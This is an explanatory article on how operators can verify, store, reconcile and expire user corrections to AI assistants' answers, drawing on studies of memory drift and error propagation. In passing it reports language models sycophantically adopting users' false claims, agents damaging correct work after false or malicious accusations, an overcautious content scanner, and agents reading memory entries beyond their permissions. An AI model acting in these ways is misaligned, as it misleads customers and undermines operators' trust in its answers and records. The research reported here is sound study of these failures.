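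A user can also be right that an answer is wrong but propose a fact that is wrong too. If the assistant says 30 days and the policy is 14, a customer who writes "60 days" has spotted an error and replaced it with another. Suppose users who spot a real error supply the right fact four times in five. The chance that the proposed fact is true is then about 51% for the first assistant and 14% for the second. A sensible response to such a comment is to send the old answer for review before publishing a new one.

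Agreement on a particular value is stronger evidence than agreement that something is wrong, because two people who misremember a number will rarely give the same wrong number. But errors aren't random, and if 60 days was the policy two years ago, many customers will remember that figure.

### Asking a model to judge the correction

The cheapest way to check a correction is to ask a language model whether the user is right. Researchers have repeatedly found that models defer to users who are wrong, a tendency called *sycophancy*. *FIGS* (2026) reports that eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic under an ordinary system prompt. A prompt to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but also led to more cold or paternalistic replies. That side effect matters little if the model only checks corrections and doesn't talk to customers.

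A user's false claim can mislead a model even when the model has good evidence. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave open models difficult research questions along with passages that contained the right answer. When the user also claimed to be certain of a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron-3-Nano and by 12.6 for the larger gpt-oss-120b. When gpt-oss lost a correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the user's claim, which is a much safer failure in a checker. The test was hard because the wrong answer was always one the model had given before seeing any evidence.

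Models that resist false claims also tend to resist true ones. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions containing assertions that conflicted with the model's own answer. Half of these assertions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's version 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus also resisted sources described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, adopting their version only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy lowered the influence of both users and reliable sources.

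False claims also had more effect when Shapira and colleagues attributed them to an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. An operator who labels every correction "expert feedback" will therefore bias the model that checks it toward accepting it.

How the user objects also affects whether a model changes its answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models on moral questions and arithmetic. On the moral questions, models differed in which kind of objection affected them. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite view, but only 4.7 points more often when the user merely disputed the answer. In arithmetic, one model worked the problem again and corrected itself, while another dropped right answers without showing any work. A checker that resists "That's wrong" may still accept "It's 60 days", so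 an operator should test it with both.

Objections can also improve a model's answers. For *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then replied, whatever the answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers the model then repairs and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

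Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The objection helps only if the model's starting accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it repairs and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B repaired 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its break-even point was 76%. It started at 66.0% and gained 5.7 points. The base-rate effect is the same as in the refund example, because an unexplained objection puts more right answers at risk when a model is right more often. But *c* and *k* aren't fixed. On easier questions, the same model started at 85.9%, abandoned far fewer right answers and still gained 3.9 points.

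Lee also found that the gain disappeared when replies were limited to 96 tokens, which were too few for the model to reason adequately. Under that limit, Qwen3-4B repaired only 12.3% of its wrong answers to the first set of questions. A checker allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" could therefore miss many real errors.

These results suggest hiding the user's claim from the model at first. The operator can give the model the question and the relevant documents, let it work out an answer, and then compare that answer with the proposed correction. None of these studies tested this method on feedback records, but it removes the pressure that caused the errors. It can't help when no document contains the fact. A model's approval of the new answer isn't much use in that case either, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models are worse at recognising repairs they couldn't have made themselves.

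### Documents, experts and direct tests

The other checks bring in information that the model lacks.

| Check | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Facts that a current, authoritative document states | The document may be the thing that is out of date |
| An expert, or whoever sets the policy | Private facts, exceptions and recent changes | Slow and expensive; experts also make mistakes |
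| Agreement among users | Common questions with many unconnected users | Shared errors; rare questions attract one comment at most |
| A model's own judgement | Errors that careful reasoning can expose, as in code or arithmetic | Can't supply unknown facts; may give way to the user |

Keeping the original source makes a model more resistant to false corrections. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared a memory that held the source with one that held only a condensed version. With the source, models could recompute an answer after a true correction and resist a false one, even when someone confidently supplied a wrong value. With only the condensed version, they could do neither. Models with the source still had trouble when a user repeated the wrong value over four turns, or when a correction came with a fabricated source that included made-up working. Anything attached to a correction therefore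 needs checking as much as the correction itself.

Existing documents are a weak check on corrections, because people often submit a correction when a document is wrong. If the policy page gives 30 days and a customer says 14, the operator can't use the page to decide which is right, but could check a dated announcement of the change or ask the person who made it. An operator who rejects every correction that conflicts with the documents will reject most of the useful ones.

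The best way to check many product facts is to try the product. Someone can log in to version 8.2 as an Analyst and see whether the password reset is available. This takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it shows only how the product behaves in that version with those settings.

The base rate also determines how strong a check has to be. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of genuine errors and wrongly confirms 10% of mistaken complaints. A correction that passes this review has a 94% chance of concerning a real error for the assistant that is wrong 15% of the time, but only a 65% chance for the one that is wrong 2% of the time. In the second case, the operator would want another check before publishing.

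Some false feedback is deliberate. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that false accusations, whether made honestly or maliciously, led AI agents to damage correct work in up to 60% of runs.

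## Drift and the spread of errors

A correction record can be true and well supported when an operator stores it but become misleading a few months later because software has shortened it or merged it with other records. This gradual change in what stored records state is called *drift*. A wrong record, whether it drifted or was false from the start, can cause wrong answers, a process called *error propagation*. If those answers become the source of new wrong records, the process is called *error reproduction*.

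Suppose a shop's record reads, "The refund period is 14 days, but customers can return faulty goods for a year." It could lead to all three problems:

1. **Drift.** A language model merges the record with others about returns and shortens it to "Customers can return goods within 14 days."
2. **Propagation.** A customer's new laptop fails on day 20. The search finds the shortened record, and the assistant tells the customer that it is too late for a refund.
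3. **Reproduction.** Once a month, another model reads past conversations and writes new entries for the corpus. It finds this one and adds, "The shop doesn't accept faulty laptops after 14 days."

Restoring the first record's original wording would not remove the laptop entry. That entry is also harder to catch, because a reviewer who looks for evidence will find a conversation that supports it.

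### How rewriting drops qualifications

A summary leaves things out, and an exception for faulty goods is easy to lose because it affects few customers. The shortened record isn't exactly false, but a model will probably treat it as the whole rule. The next rewrite usually starts from the shortened text, so even a careful model can't restore the exception. If each rewrite had a 5% chance of dropping the exception, the exception would have about a 36% chance of surviving 20 rewrites.

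*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary changes this to "likes spicy food", a later one to "loves very spicy food", and the assistant eventually suggests ghost pepper wings. The example is invented, but Liu and Zhao's notes drifted similarly over four rounds of rewriting, losing details of timing and presenting plans as completed events.

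Lam and colleagues propose measuring drift as

δ(*M*, *K*) = 1 − sim( *E*(*M*), *E*(*K*) )

Here *M* is the memory after some number of updates and *K* is a fully accurate memory. *E* converts each into an embedding, and sim is cosine similarity, so δ is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. *K* is unavailable in practice, so Lam and colleagues suggest using a permanent log of the original observations instead.

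The main weakness is that embeddings mostly capture a text's topic. "Faulty goods are exempt from the 14-day limit" and "Faulty goods are not exempt from the 14-day limit" share a topic and nearly all their words, so δ could be tiny although the second reverses the first. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that embedding similarity can overlook contradictions. An embedding of the whole store would be even less sensitive, since one reversed fact among thousands would hardly change it. δ can also rise when the shop changes its policy and someone correctly updates the record, because the memory moves away from the old log. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to tell drift from a legitimate update.

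A more direct test is to keep a few questions for each record whose answers depend on its exceptions, such as "Can I return a faulty laptop after three weeks?", and ask them again after every rewrite.

Lam and colleagues also argue that checking a memory against the log at regular intervals limits drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total after *T* updates could reach *T*ε. If the system repairs the memory every *N* updates, the total can reach only about *N*ε before the next repair, plus any error the last repair missed. With ε at 0.002, for example, 500 updates could add up to 1.0, while a repair every 10 updates would keep the total near 0.02. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that each repair removes nearly all the accumulated error, and the paper has no experiments showing that a model can do this. Keeping the originals is still sound advice, because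 nobody can restore a lost exception without them.

### Memories that got worse with use

Rewriting can also erase most of a memory at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, studied an agent that operated simulated everyday apps and kept notes on what worked. At every step, a model rewrote the notes in full. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. The researchers call this *context collapse*. They report one case, so it isn't clear how often it happens.

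The ACE system stores notes as separate entries with identification numbers. A model writes small additions, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so one bad rewrite can't erase everything. Correction records already have this form if the operator keeps each as its own entry. However, ACE compares embeddings to find and delete near-duplicates, so it might delete a rule as a duplicate of its opposite.

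Gradual decline is better documented. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a set of written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 with the lessons in its context. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the solutions didn't cause the decline.

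Choosing puzzles that the model had just solved exaggerates the fall somewhat, because some of those successes may have been lucky. But the fall was still large on a set of 33 puzzles, a bigger sample, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten tries without memory. Its average accuracy on these fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates from correct answers.

The researchers then restricted what the model could do at each update.

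| How the model updated its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote earlier lessons (the usual method) | 43.2% |
| Added lessons after reading the earlier ones, which it couldn't change | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but couldn't rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original attempts and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Reading earlier lessons seems to have done more harm than rewriting them, although the paper describes rewriting as the most damaging single step. Banning rewrites gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20. A model that has just read a flawed lesson seems to repeat the flaw in the next one it writes. This is a reason to write each correction record from the user's comment and conversation, without showing the writer similar records. Checking for conflicts can be a separate step.

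Many of the faulty lessons had lost the conditions under which they applied. In a series of 15 science tasks, a memory that a model kept updating across all the tasks gained overgeneralised entries about five times as fast as memories written for one task at a time. Stronger models also declined. When four recent models managed their own memories over 400 steps, each improved at first and then lost 10 to 22 points from its peak. GPT-5.5 ended below its score without memory (68% compared with 78%), while Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its score without memory (48% compared with 40%). Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested seven published memory systems, including ACE, and each fell from its best score in at least one setting. Separate entries therefore reduce the risk of sudden collapse but don't guarantee that a memory stays useful.

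An error can also survive rewriting while the facts around it change. Choi and colleagues followed an agent that rewrote a summary of its situation after every action. One summary put the agent in the bathroom and an unknown substance in a metal pot. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The new summary corrected the location but kept the substance, and later summaries repeated this error despite further observations of an empty pot. The location later became wrong again. The claim about the pot eventually grew vague and disappeared, but no summary ever included the fact that the pot was empty.

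The researchers selected this single run of a small model because it showed the problem, so it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. It does show that an error can disappear from a memory without being corrected. If the shop's software drops the false statement about faulty laptops without restoring the one-year rule, the assistant still can't give the right answer.

### How a wrong record spreads into answers

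To measure propagation, researchers must separate the effect of a wrong record from other causes of wrong answers. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, did this by planting errors in the memory of an assistant that had long conversations containing text and pictures. They chose questions that the assistant answered correctly, then edited the records behind those answers. Some edits replaced a fact with a plausible wrong value, and others removed the fact. For comparison, they also made harmless edits that only reordered the sentences. The assistant then continued to the end of the conversation, updating its memory as usual, and they asked it the questions again.

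| | Fact replaced | Fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted | 133 | 130 |
| Error still in memory at the end | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong answers | 45% | 28% |
| Wrong answers after a harmless edit | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong answers that quoted an altered record | 97% | 62% |

A wrong value raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 53), compared with 25 points for a missing value. A model that lacks a fact may look elsewhere or decline to answer, but a model with a wrong value can quote it, and a customer who checks the citation will find that the record contains the claim. An operator who accepts an answer because it cites a correction record is checking only that the model read the record properly, not that the record is correct.

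The damage depended on what else was in memory. Wrong values raised failures by 68 points when nothing else contained the fact, but by only 10 points when other records or pictures still supported the right answer. The usual advice to remove conflicting documents therefore carries a risk. It helps when an old policy page stops a model from using a true correction, as in the tests of outdated facts, but it can also remove a correct page that would protect customers from a false correction. A record about something that no document mentions has no such protection, so it should be checked most carefully before publication.

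The assistant was also poor at finding these errors itself. Jiang and colleagues built a repair system in which the model works backward from its answer, checking first whether the retrieved records contain the facts it needs, then whether other records or earlier versions do. When the model was not told that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in two-thirds of the cases with a replaced fact. When told, it mostly attributed the error to its own misreading, because the record appeared to support the answer. They also ran the system with a smaller model on ordinary questions about the same conversations, again without telling it which answers were wrong. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%.

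These figures come from tests that planted one error at a time, always in a fact that the test question needed. The 43 points therefore measure the harm only to questions that depend on a bad record. Jiang and colleagues also discarded each repair before the next question, so the tests don't show whether fixing a record helps later users.

### Errors that change the next question

A wrong answer can affect a conversation even if nobody stores it, because the user may believe it. A customer wrongly told that a faulty laptop is too old to return might next ask where to sell it for parts. The assistant could answer that question correctly without mentioning the one-year rule.

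Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated this route from the one through memory. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns, with a language model playing the user, and prepared a correct and an incorrect version of the assistant's third reply. They then ran each conversation in four ways:

| | The simulated user saw the correct reply | The simulated user saw the wrong reply |
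|---|---|---|
| **Memory stored the correct reply** | No error | Error through the user's questions only |
| **Memory stored the wrong reply** | Error through memory only | Error through both |

Subtracting the error rate in the top left cell from the others gives the effect of each route. Memory had the larger and longer-lasting effect in both small models tested. The routes' combined effect was usually no more than the sum of their separate effects, probably because an answer that both routes would make wrong counts as only one error.

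The error soon faded from ordinary conversation. With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of replies containing the planted error was 58 percentage points higher than in the clean version at the next turn, but only 4 points higher after 12 turns. Much of this drop occurred because the conversation had moved on. When the researchers asked about the fact directly, the error appeared more often and persisted for longer. An operator who samples recent answers could therefore conclude that an error has gone when it can still appear if a customer asks about that fact.

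In another test, Xiao and colleagues repaired the damage shortly after the error. Restoring only the conversation reduced the remaining error by 27.5%, restoring only the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3%. The researchers had a clean copy of everything to restore, which an operator will have only if it keeps earlier versions. For shared corrections, the result suggests that operators should withdraw the bad record first and then, where possible, tell the customers who received the wrong answer.

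The error gradually disappeared from a memory that a model kept rewriting, but it stayed in one that stored each exchange as a separate entry. Correction records are also separate entries, which protects true records from drift but preserves false ones until somebody removes them.

### How wrong records produce new ones

Errors can reproduce only if the system's own output becomes material for new records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied this in agents that learn from their own attempts at tasks. These agents can store a raw record of each attempt, listing what they did, what they observed and whether they succeeded. They can also store *abstractions*, such as rules and strategies that a model infers from those records. A bad rule can shape the agent's next attempt, and a model that reads the record of that attempt may infer the same rule again. Deleting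 the original rule leaves both the record and the new rule in place.

Wang and colleagues designed an agent that keeps only raw records, to prevent stored rules from directly influencing later tasks. For each task, the agent retrieves records of similar attempts and, based on what worked on similar tasks, either uses them as they are or has a model infer guidance from them. It discards the guidance afterward. The researchers compared this approach with three other kinds of memory, using three open models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science.

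| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Raw records, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |
| Raw records only | 53.5% |
| Raw records and abstractions | 49.3% |
| Abstractions only | 49.0% |

An agent with no memory averaged about 41%, so even stored abstractions helped overall, but adding them to raw records lowered the average. The best system also had a better way of choosing how to use its records, so its lead doesn't come only from discarding guidance. Another comparison changed only whether the agent kept the guidance it had written. Discarding it raised success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 points.

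That is good evidence against storing inferred rules by default, but it doesn't prove that bad rules led to more bad rules. Stored rules could have done all the harm directly, by misleading the agent or taking up space in its context. To test whether the errors spread, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if tasks that used it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules written from attempts that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points.

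Wang and colleagues caution that this is only an association. Hard tasks could explain it, since an agent tends to fail on them whichever rule it uses, which would make both the old rule and the new one look bad. The paper also doesn't give the number of rules in each group. Reproduction is a plausible mechanism with some evidence behind it, but it is much less certain than propagation.

Checking rules before storing them gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only abstractions. But adding the screened rules to the agent that discards its guidance lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Both results are averages without a measure of uncertainty. They suggest a rule can pass a reasonable check and still be less useful than the records it came from.

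### An illustrative model of growth

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when reproduction would matter. Wang and colleagues warn against treating their measure as a growth rate, and nobody has measured a growth rate for correction records.

Suppose that a store has *n* wrong records, that each leads to an average of *b* new ones per cycle, and that the operator finds and removes a share *r* of the existing ones. The number in the next cycle is

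*n* × (1 + *b* − *r*)

If there are initially 10 wrong records and each produces 0.15 new ones per cycle, the operator must remove 15% per cycle to keep the total at 10. Removing only 10% lets the total grow by 5% per cycle, reaching about 27 after 20 cycles. Removing 20% shrinks it by 5% per cycle, leaving about 4 after the same period. A modest change in how many errors the operator finds can therefore determine whether they accumulate.

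Users also keep submitting false corrections. If two get through review each cycle, the number of wrong records eventually settles at 2/(*r* − *b*), provided *r* is larger than *b*. With 20% removal and the same 15% reproduction rate, that is 40 wrong records, even though 20% removal looked sufficient when no new errors arrived. If wrong records never produced others, the total would settle at 10, the same as if reproduction continued and the removal rate rose to 35%.

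The model treats all wrong records alike. This is optimistic because operators will find the obvious errors first, and the remaining errors may be the ones that look best supported.

### What changes when people approve each record

Most of these studies concern agents that learn from their own attempts or assistants that keep notes on one user. In Hazoom and colleagues' system, each record starts with a user's comment, covers one correction and normally goes to a person for approval. These differences should prevent some of the ways errors spread, though none of the studies tested this.

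A record's text can drift only if it is rewritten, so a record left unedited after approval can't drift, although it can still become outdated. But FLARE, ERASE and INO all rewrite what they store. INO does so before approval, so a reviewer can catch unsupported additions. A monthly merge after approval has no such check unless the operator adds one.

Reproduction should be much rarer, because the information comes from a user and not from the assistant, but it could still happen. The model that writes a record also reads the answer that the user rated, so it could copy an error from that answer into the record. Users who learned something false from the assistant may submit it as a correction elsewhere. Employees may also paste an assistant's answer into a help article, which the software later adds to the corpus as an ordinary document. The last route seems the most worrying, since the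 article would look like independent confirmation of the record behind the answer.

Once a false record is approved, it reaches every customer who asks a relevant question, and the approval may make people less inclined to doubt it. Jiang and colleagues' results are therefore the most relevant of these to correction records, even though they come from a different kind of memory.

### Keeping the records that people like

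An operator with thousands of records might use ratings to decide which to keep, but this could gradually fill the store with errors that users like. Suppose answers based on a true record of a 14-day period get 8 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down because customers dislike the policy, while answers based on a false record of a 60-day period get 19 thumbs-up and 1 thumbs-down. A rule that keeps only records with mostly positive ratings would delete the true one.

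Direct evidence for this is lacking. OpenAI partly traced a model's flattery to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but those ratings were used to train the model's weights, and the closest studies of stored text concern personal memories. *PersistBench* describes *memory-induced sycophancy*, in which an answer that should be neutral and factual shifts towards beliefs the user expressed earlier. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that the user doesn't have to repeat the belief, so a single remark can affect many later answers.

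*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested conversations in which simulated users expressed misconceptions and the assistant either supported them or pushed back. With Zep, a commercial memory system, later answers to moral questions were sycophantic 24.8% of the time after a supportive assistant and 15.7% after a critical one. On science questions, the rates were 8.5% and 3.6%. The memory had apparently kept some of the assistant's attitude as well as the user's claim. If users rate supportive replies more highly, a system that remembers only well-rated conversations would keep more of the conversations that lead to sycophancy. This is an inference, but each part of it has some support. Sycophancy also fell sharply when the user admitted the mistake, so it is worth recording when a user withdraws a claim.

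Scores that are more objective than customer approval don't necessarily solve the problem. AutoRefine, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested, regularly deleted the rules that scored worst on task success. It did better than an ordinary store of abstractions in one of six settings, equally well in one and worse in four, though it also differed in how it wrote and retrieved rules. Ratings are probably more useful for choosing which records to check. A sudden run of thumbs-down on answers that cite the same record is a good reason to check it, as is unusually high approval of a record that promises customers more than the shop's written policy.

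## Approving, reconciling, expiring and withdrawing corrections

In the system that Hazoom and colleagues describe, a new correction record stays unpublished until someone at the customer's company approves it, either an administrator or the *knowledge owner*, an employee responsible for the subject. The record's provenance stays attached, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the logs. A company can also choose to publish records automatically, without review.

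### Reviewing before or after publication

Reviewing every correction before publishing it takes staff time and delays the true ones. Publishing corrections automatically avoids both problems, but false corrections then reach customers until somebody notices. The better choice depends partly on how likely a correction is to be true.

Take the two assistants from the earlier Bayes calculation, one wrong in 15% of its answers and the other in 2%. Suppose ten customers a day ask about the refund period and the reviewer takes 14 days.

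| | Assistant wrong 15% of the time | Assistant wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the proposed correction is true | 51% | 14% |
| Chance that the old answer was right | 36% | 83% |
| Expected wrong answers from waiting for review | 71 | 19 |
| Expected wrong answers from publishing at once | 51 | 116 |

In the remaining cases both answers are wrong, so publishing changes nothing. Publishing at once does somewhat less harm than reviewing first with the weaker assistant, but about six times more with the better one. This comparison treats every wrong answer as equally bad. If wrongly promising a 60-day refund costs the shop twice as much as wrongly refusing one, reviewing first is better with both assistants. A one-day review would cut all four totals to a fourteenth, so a faster reviewer helps under either policy.

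The calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) list operator bias and bottlenecks as the main weaknesses of human approval. Automatic tests, by contrast, can select only for what somebody has found a way to measure. In the researchers' own group of AI agents, three plausible but false entries stayed in an unreviewed memory file until an audit found them. A fabrication also occurred after they introduced approval. They don't report how many entries they audited, so these cases show that errors can occur with or without approval, but not how often.

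An operator can reasonably vary the approval rule by subject. Corrections about refunds, permissions or safety should wait for a person to approve them, but one about where to find the export button can go live without review, because an error there would waste a minute and the next user would probably notice it.

### Automatic checks and votes at SAP

*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a more automated system, which selected teams at SAP, a business-software company, use to share what their coding assistants learn. An assistant writes useful lessons in designated files. When it finishes a task, a script checks those files for changes and asks the programmer for permission to send them. If the programmer agrees, software selects what to publish.

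Language models turn each contribution into short questions and answers. A scanner checks each entry for passwords, personal data and unsafe code, and can accept, rewrite or drop it. Another step compares the entry with existing ones. By 22 July 2026, the system had processed 900 contributions, of which 483 produced a total of 1,144 entries and 417 produced none. The logs don't show which step stopped those 417, but developers who reviewed some of them found that almost all repeated existing knowledge.

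The developers tested the scanner on 56 invented cases, three times each. It responded appropriately in 135 of the 168 runs and was more cautious than necessary in the other 33. It never accepted unsafe content, but the developers wrote both the cases and the acceptable responses, and zero failures in 56 cases is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%. The scanner also doesn't check whether an entry is true.

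Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that a wrong entry can keep reaching programmers until enough of them vote against it. Votes feed into a trust score from 0 to 10, which also depends on the entry's age and whether it includes examples and caveats. The part based on votes is

*B* = (*vR* + *mC*) / (*v* + *m*)

Here *v* is the number of votes and *R* is the share that are positive. *C* is the score assumed before anyone votes, and *m* is the weight of that assumption, measured in votes. If *C* is 0.5 and *m* is 10, a single downvote lowers *B* only from 0.50 to 0.45, which protects a good record from one annoyed user. Twenty downvotes lower it to 0.17. But if only 0.6% of uses bring a rating, as with Google's coding assistant, a record needs about 3,300 uses to collect 20 votes.

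Votes are therefore a slow way to remove a false record. A written objection that explains the error should go straight to the record's owner. The trust score is also unproven, since nobody has yet tested whether higher-scoring entries help programmers more. The whole system's effect on their work is still being evaluated.

### Who may write a fact that others will be told

Each account at SAP gets one vote per entry in each of two channels, one for people and one for agents. This makes it harder for one person to promote a false record, but it doesn't settle who has the authority to state a fact. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, suggest dividing this authority by subject, so that not everyone who can read a rule can change it. In their example, procurement experts own the rules for matching invoices to orders,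 finance owns payment policy, and local managers own their subsidiary's exceptions.

Whether someone is a good source depends on the claim. A customer can credibly report that the shop refused a refund on day 15, but has no authority to set the refund period. So anyone should be able to propose a correction, but only the owner of the subject should be able to publish it. This also limits deliberate abuse. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems with lasting memories, warns that harmful text stored during one ordinary conversation can take effect much later, so checking only the current conversation won't catch it.

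Permissions help only if the software enforces them on every route to a record. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that groups of AI agents share. An agent with permission to write only within its own group could fetch another group's entry by its ID. The service had identified the agent correctly but checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer account. The company fixed this the next day, and all 36 later attempts failed.

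The researchers also found that 72 of 164 searches limited to the agent's own group returned an entry that the agent shouldn't have seen, although they found no such leaks in a separate test of 80 searches. They deserve credit for publishing these failures, but some of them work for the company that makes MemClaw, so an outside test would be stronger evidence for the successes they report.

### When two corrections disagree

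Two true records can look contradictory if they cover different purchases or dates. An operator needs to distinguish these cases from real contradictions before removing anything.

| Relation | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The refund period is 14 days" and "The refund period is 60 days", for the same purchases | Find out which is true and withdraw the other |
| Different scope | 14 days for online orders and 30 days for purchases in the shop | Keep both and state where each applies |
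| Replacement over time | 30 days until 28 February 2026 and 14 days from 1 March | Keep both dates and use the current rule by default |

Two records contradict each other only if they give different values for the same fact and both their scopes and their dates overlap. A record without a date effectively applies at all times, so an undated "The refund period is 30 days" will contradict every later change. Some overlaps are intentional. For example, a right to return faulty goods for a year is an exception to the 14-day rule, so the more specific record should take priority.

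Software can't always recognise an exception. In one example from Kirchdorfer and colleagues, a company accepts invoice discrepancies of up to 250 euros, but one plant has a lower limit. A person has to decide whether the plant may set its own limit. If head office later cuts the general limit to 100 euros, the new limit replaces the old one, and the plant's limit may need review too. Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose storing where a rule applies separately from what it requires, which makes rules easier to compare.

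Bang and colleagues' tests showed that unresolved contradictions are harmful, so it helps if software can detect them. Margalit and colleagues tested this with 200 pairs of conflicting entries, such as two different regions for the same computer service. In all 90 cases where both entries reached the memory, the memory service marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But a duplicate filter ran first and rejected 206 of the 400 entries, so the memory service recorded a replacement in only 98 of the 200 pairs.

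The same fault could easily block corrections. "The refund period is 30 days" and "The refund period is 14 days" are nearly identical as text, so a duplicate filter may discard the correction. The proportion of entries rejected could be much lower in ordinary use than in the test, where many rejected entries were exact copies, partly because the researchers' wording lacked variety. They sensibly propose checking for contradictions before duplicates.

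The test counted a case as successful if the newer entry replaced the older one, regardless of which was true. Under that rule, a customer who wrongly writes "60 days" on Tuesday would replace a correct record from Monday. The rule works only when the newer entry comes from someone with the authority to change the fact.

### Overwriting, archiving or keeping every version

When a new record replaces an old one, the operator can overwrite the old record, archive it where ordinary searches won't find it, or leave both searchable. Overwriting is tidy, but the assistant then can't answer a customer who bought under the previous policy, and a mistaken replacement is harder to reverse. Cuadros and colleagues add that erasing a false record removes the evidence that it was false, and that evidence might have stopped someone from submitting it again.

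*Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that keeps every document in full, with its date, and leaves the answering model to choose between versions. If a question concerns a particular date, the search excludes documents written later. The main test, OrgMemBench, contains 443 dated documents from a fictional organisation, covering 18 months in which later decisions revise earlier ones. The table shows scores out of 100 with GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model. "Audit replay" is the benchmark's name for questions that go back over the record.

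| System | What it keeps | Replaced decisions | Contradictions | Audit replay | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Extracted facts, overwritten when they conflict | 40.8 | 52.8 | 25.1 | 36.9 |
| Zep | Extracted facts with dates | 31.4 | 43.3 | 76.8 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary RAG | The original text, in pieces | 66.1 | 75.4 | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| Mem++ | Whole documents with dates | 67.7 | 47.2 | 83.0 | 57.6 |

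The two systems that kept the original text did best overall. Yehia and colleagues suggest that overwriting explains Mem0's low score on replaced decisions, but Zep kept the old facts and scored even lower. Extracting facts may have lowered scores more than overwriting them did, because a short fact can leave out the reasons and conditions in the document.

The case for Mem++ over ordinary RAG is weak. Its overall lead comes almost entirely from audit replay, where the date filter presumably helped, and it did much worse on contradictions with both answering models tested. The comparison used only 73 questions. In a separate test, switching off a feature changed the score by 2.0 points even though the retrieved text was identical, so a lead of 2.6 points could be mostly noise. The benchmark also gave every document the same placeholder author, so the results don't show whether an assistant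 can settle a disagreement between documents by considering who wrote them.

Archiving seems the best default for shared corrections. The earlier tests of outdated facts showed that models often give the old value when both versions are in the context. An archived record stays out of ordinary answers, but the software can still retrieve it for a question about an earlier purchase. However, none of these studies compared all three policies on user corrections.

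### Expiry dates and version limits

Suppose the shop announces on 20 February that the refund period will fall to 14 days on 1 March. A filter that uses the announcement date would wrongly apply the 14-day period to a purchase made on 25 February. A record therefore needs both the date the rule takes effect and the date the record was stored. The storage date helps establish what information the assistant could have retrieved when it gave a disputed answer.

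Some facts have a known end date. If the shop extends its refund period until 15 January for the holidays, software can remove the record on that date. The ordinary 14-day period has no known end date, so its record needs a review date instead. Removing that record automatically after six months could bring back the original error, because the search might then find only the old policy page.

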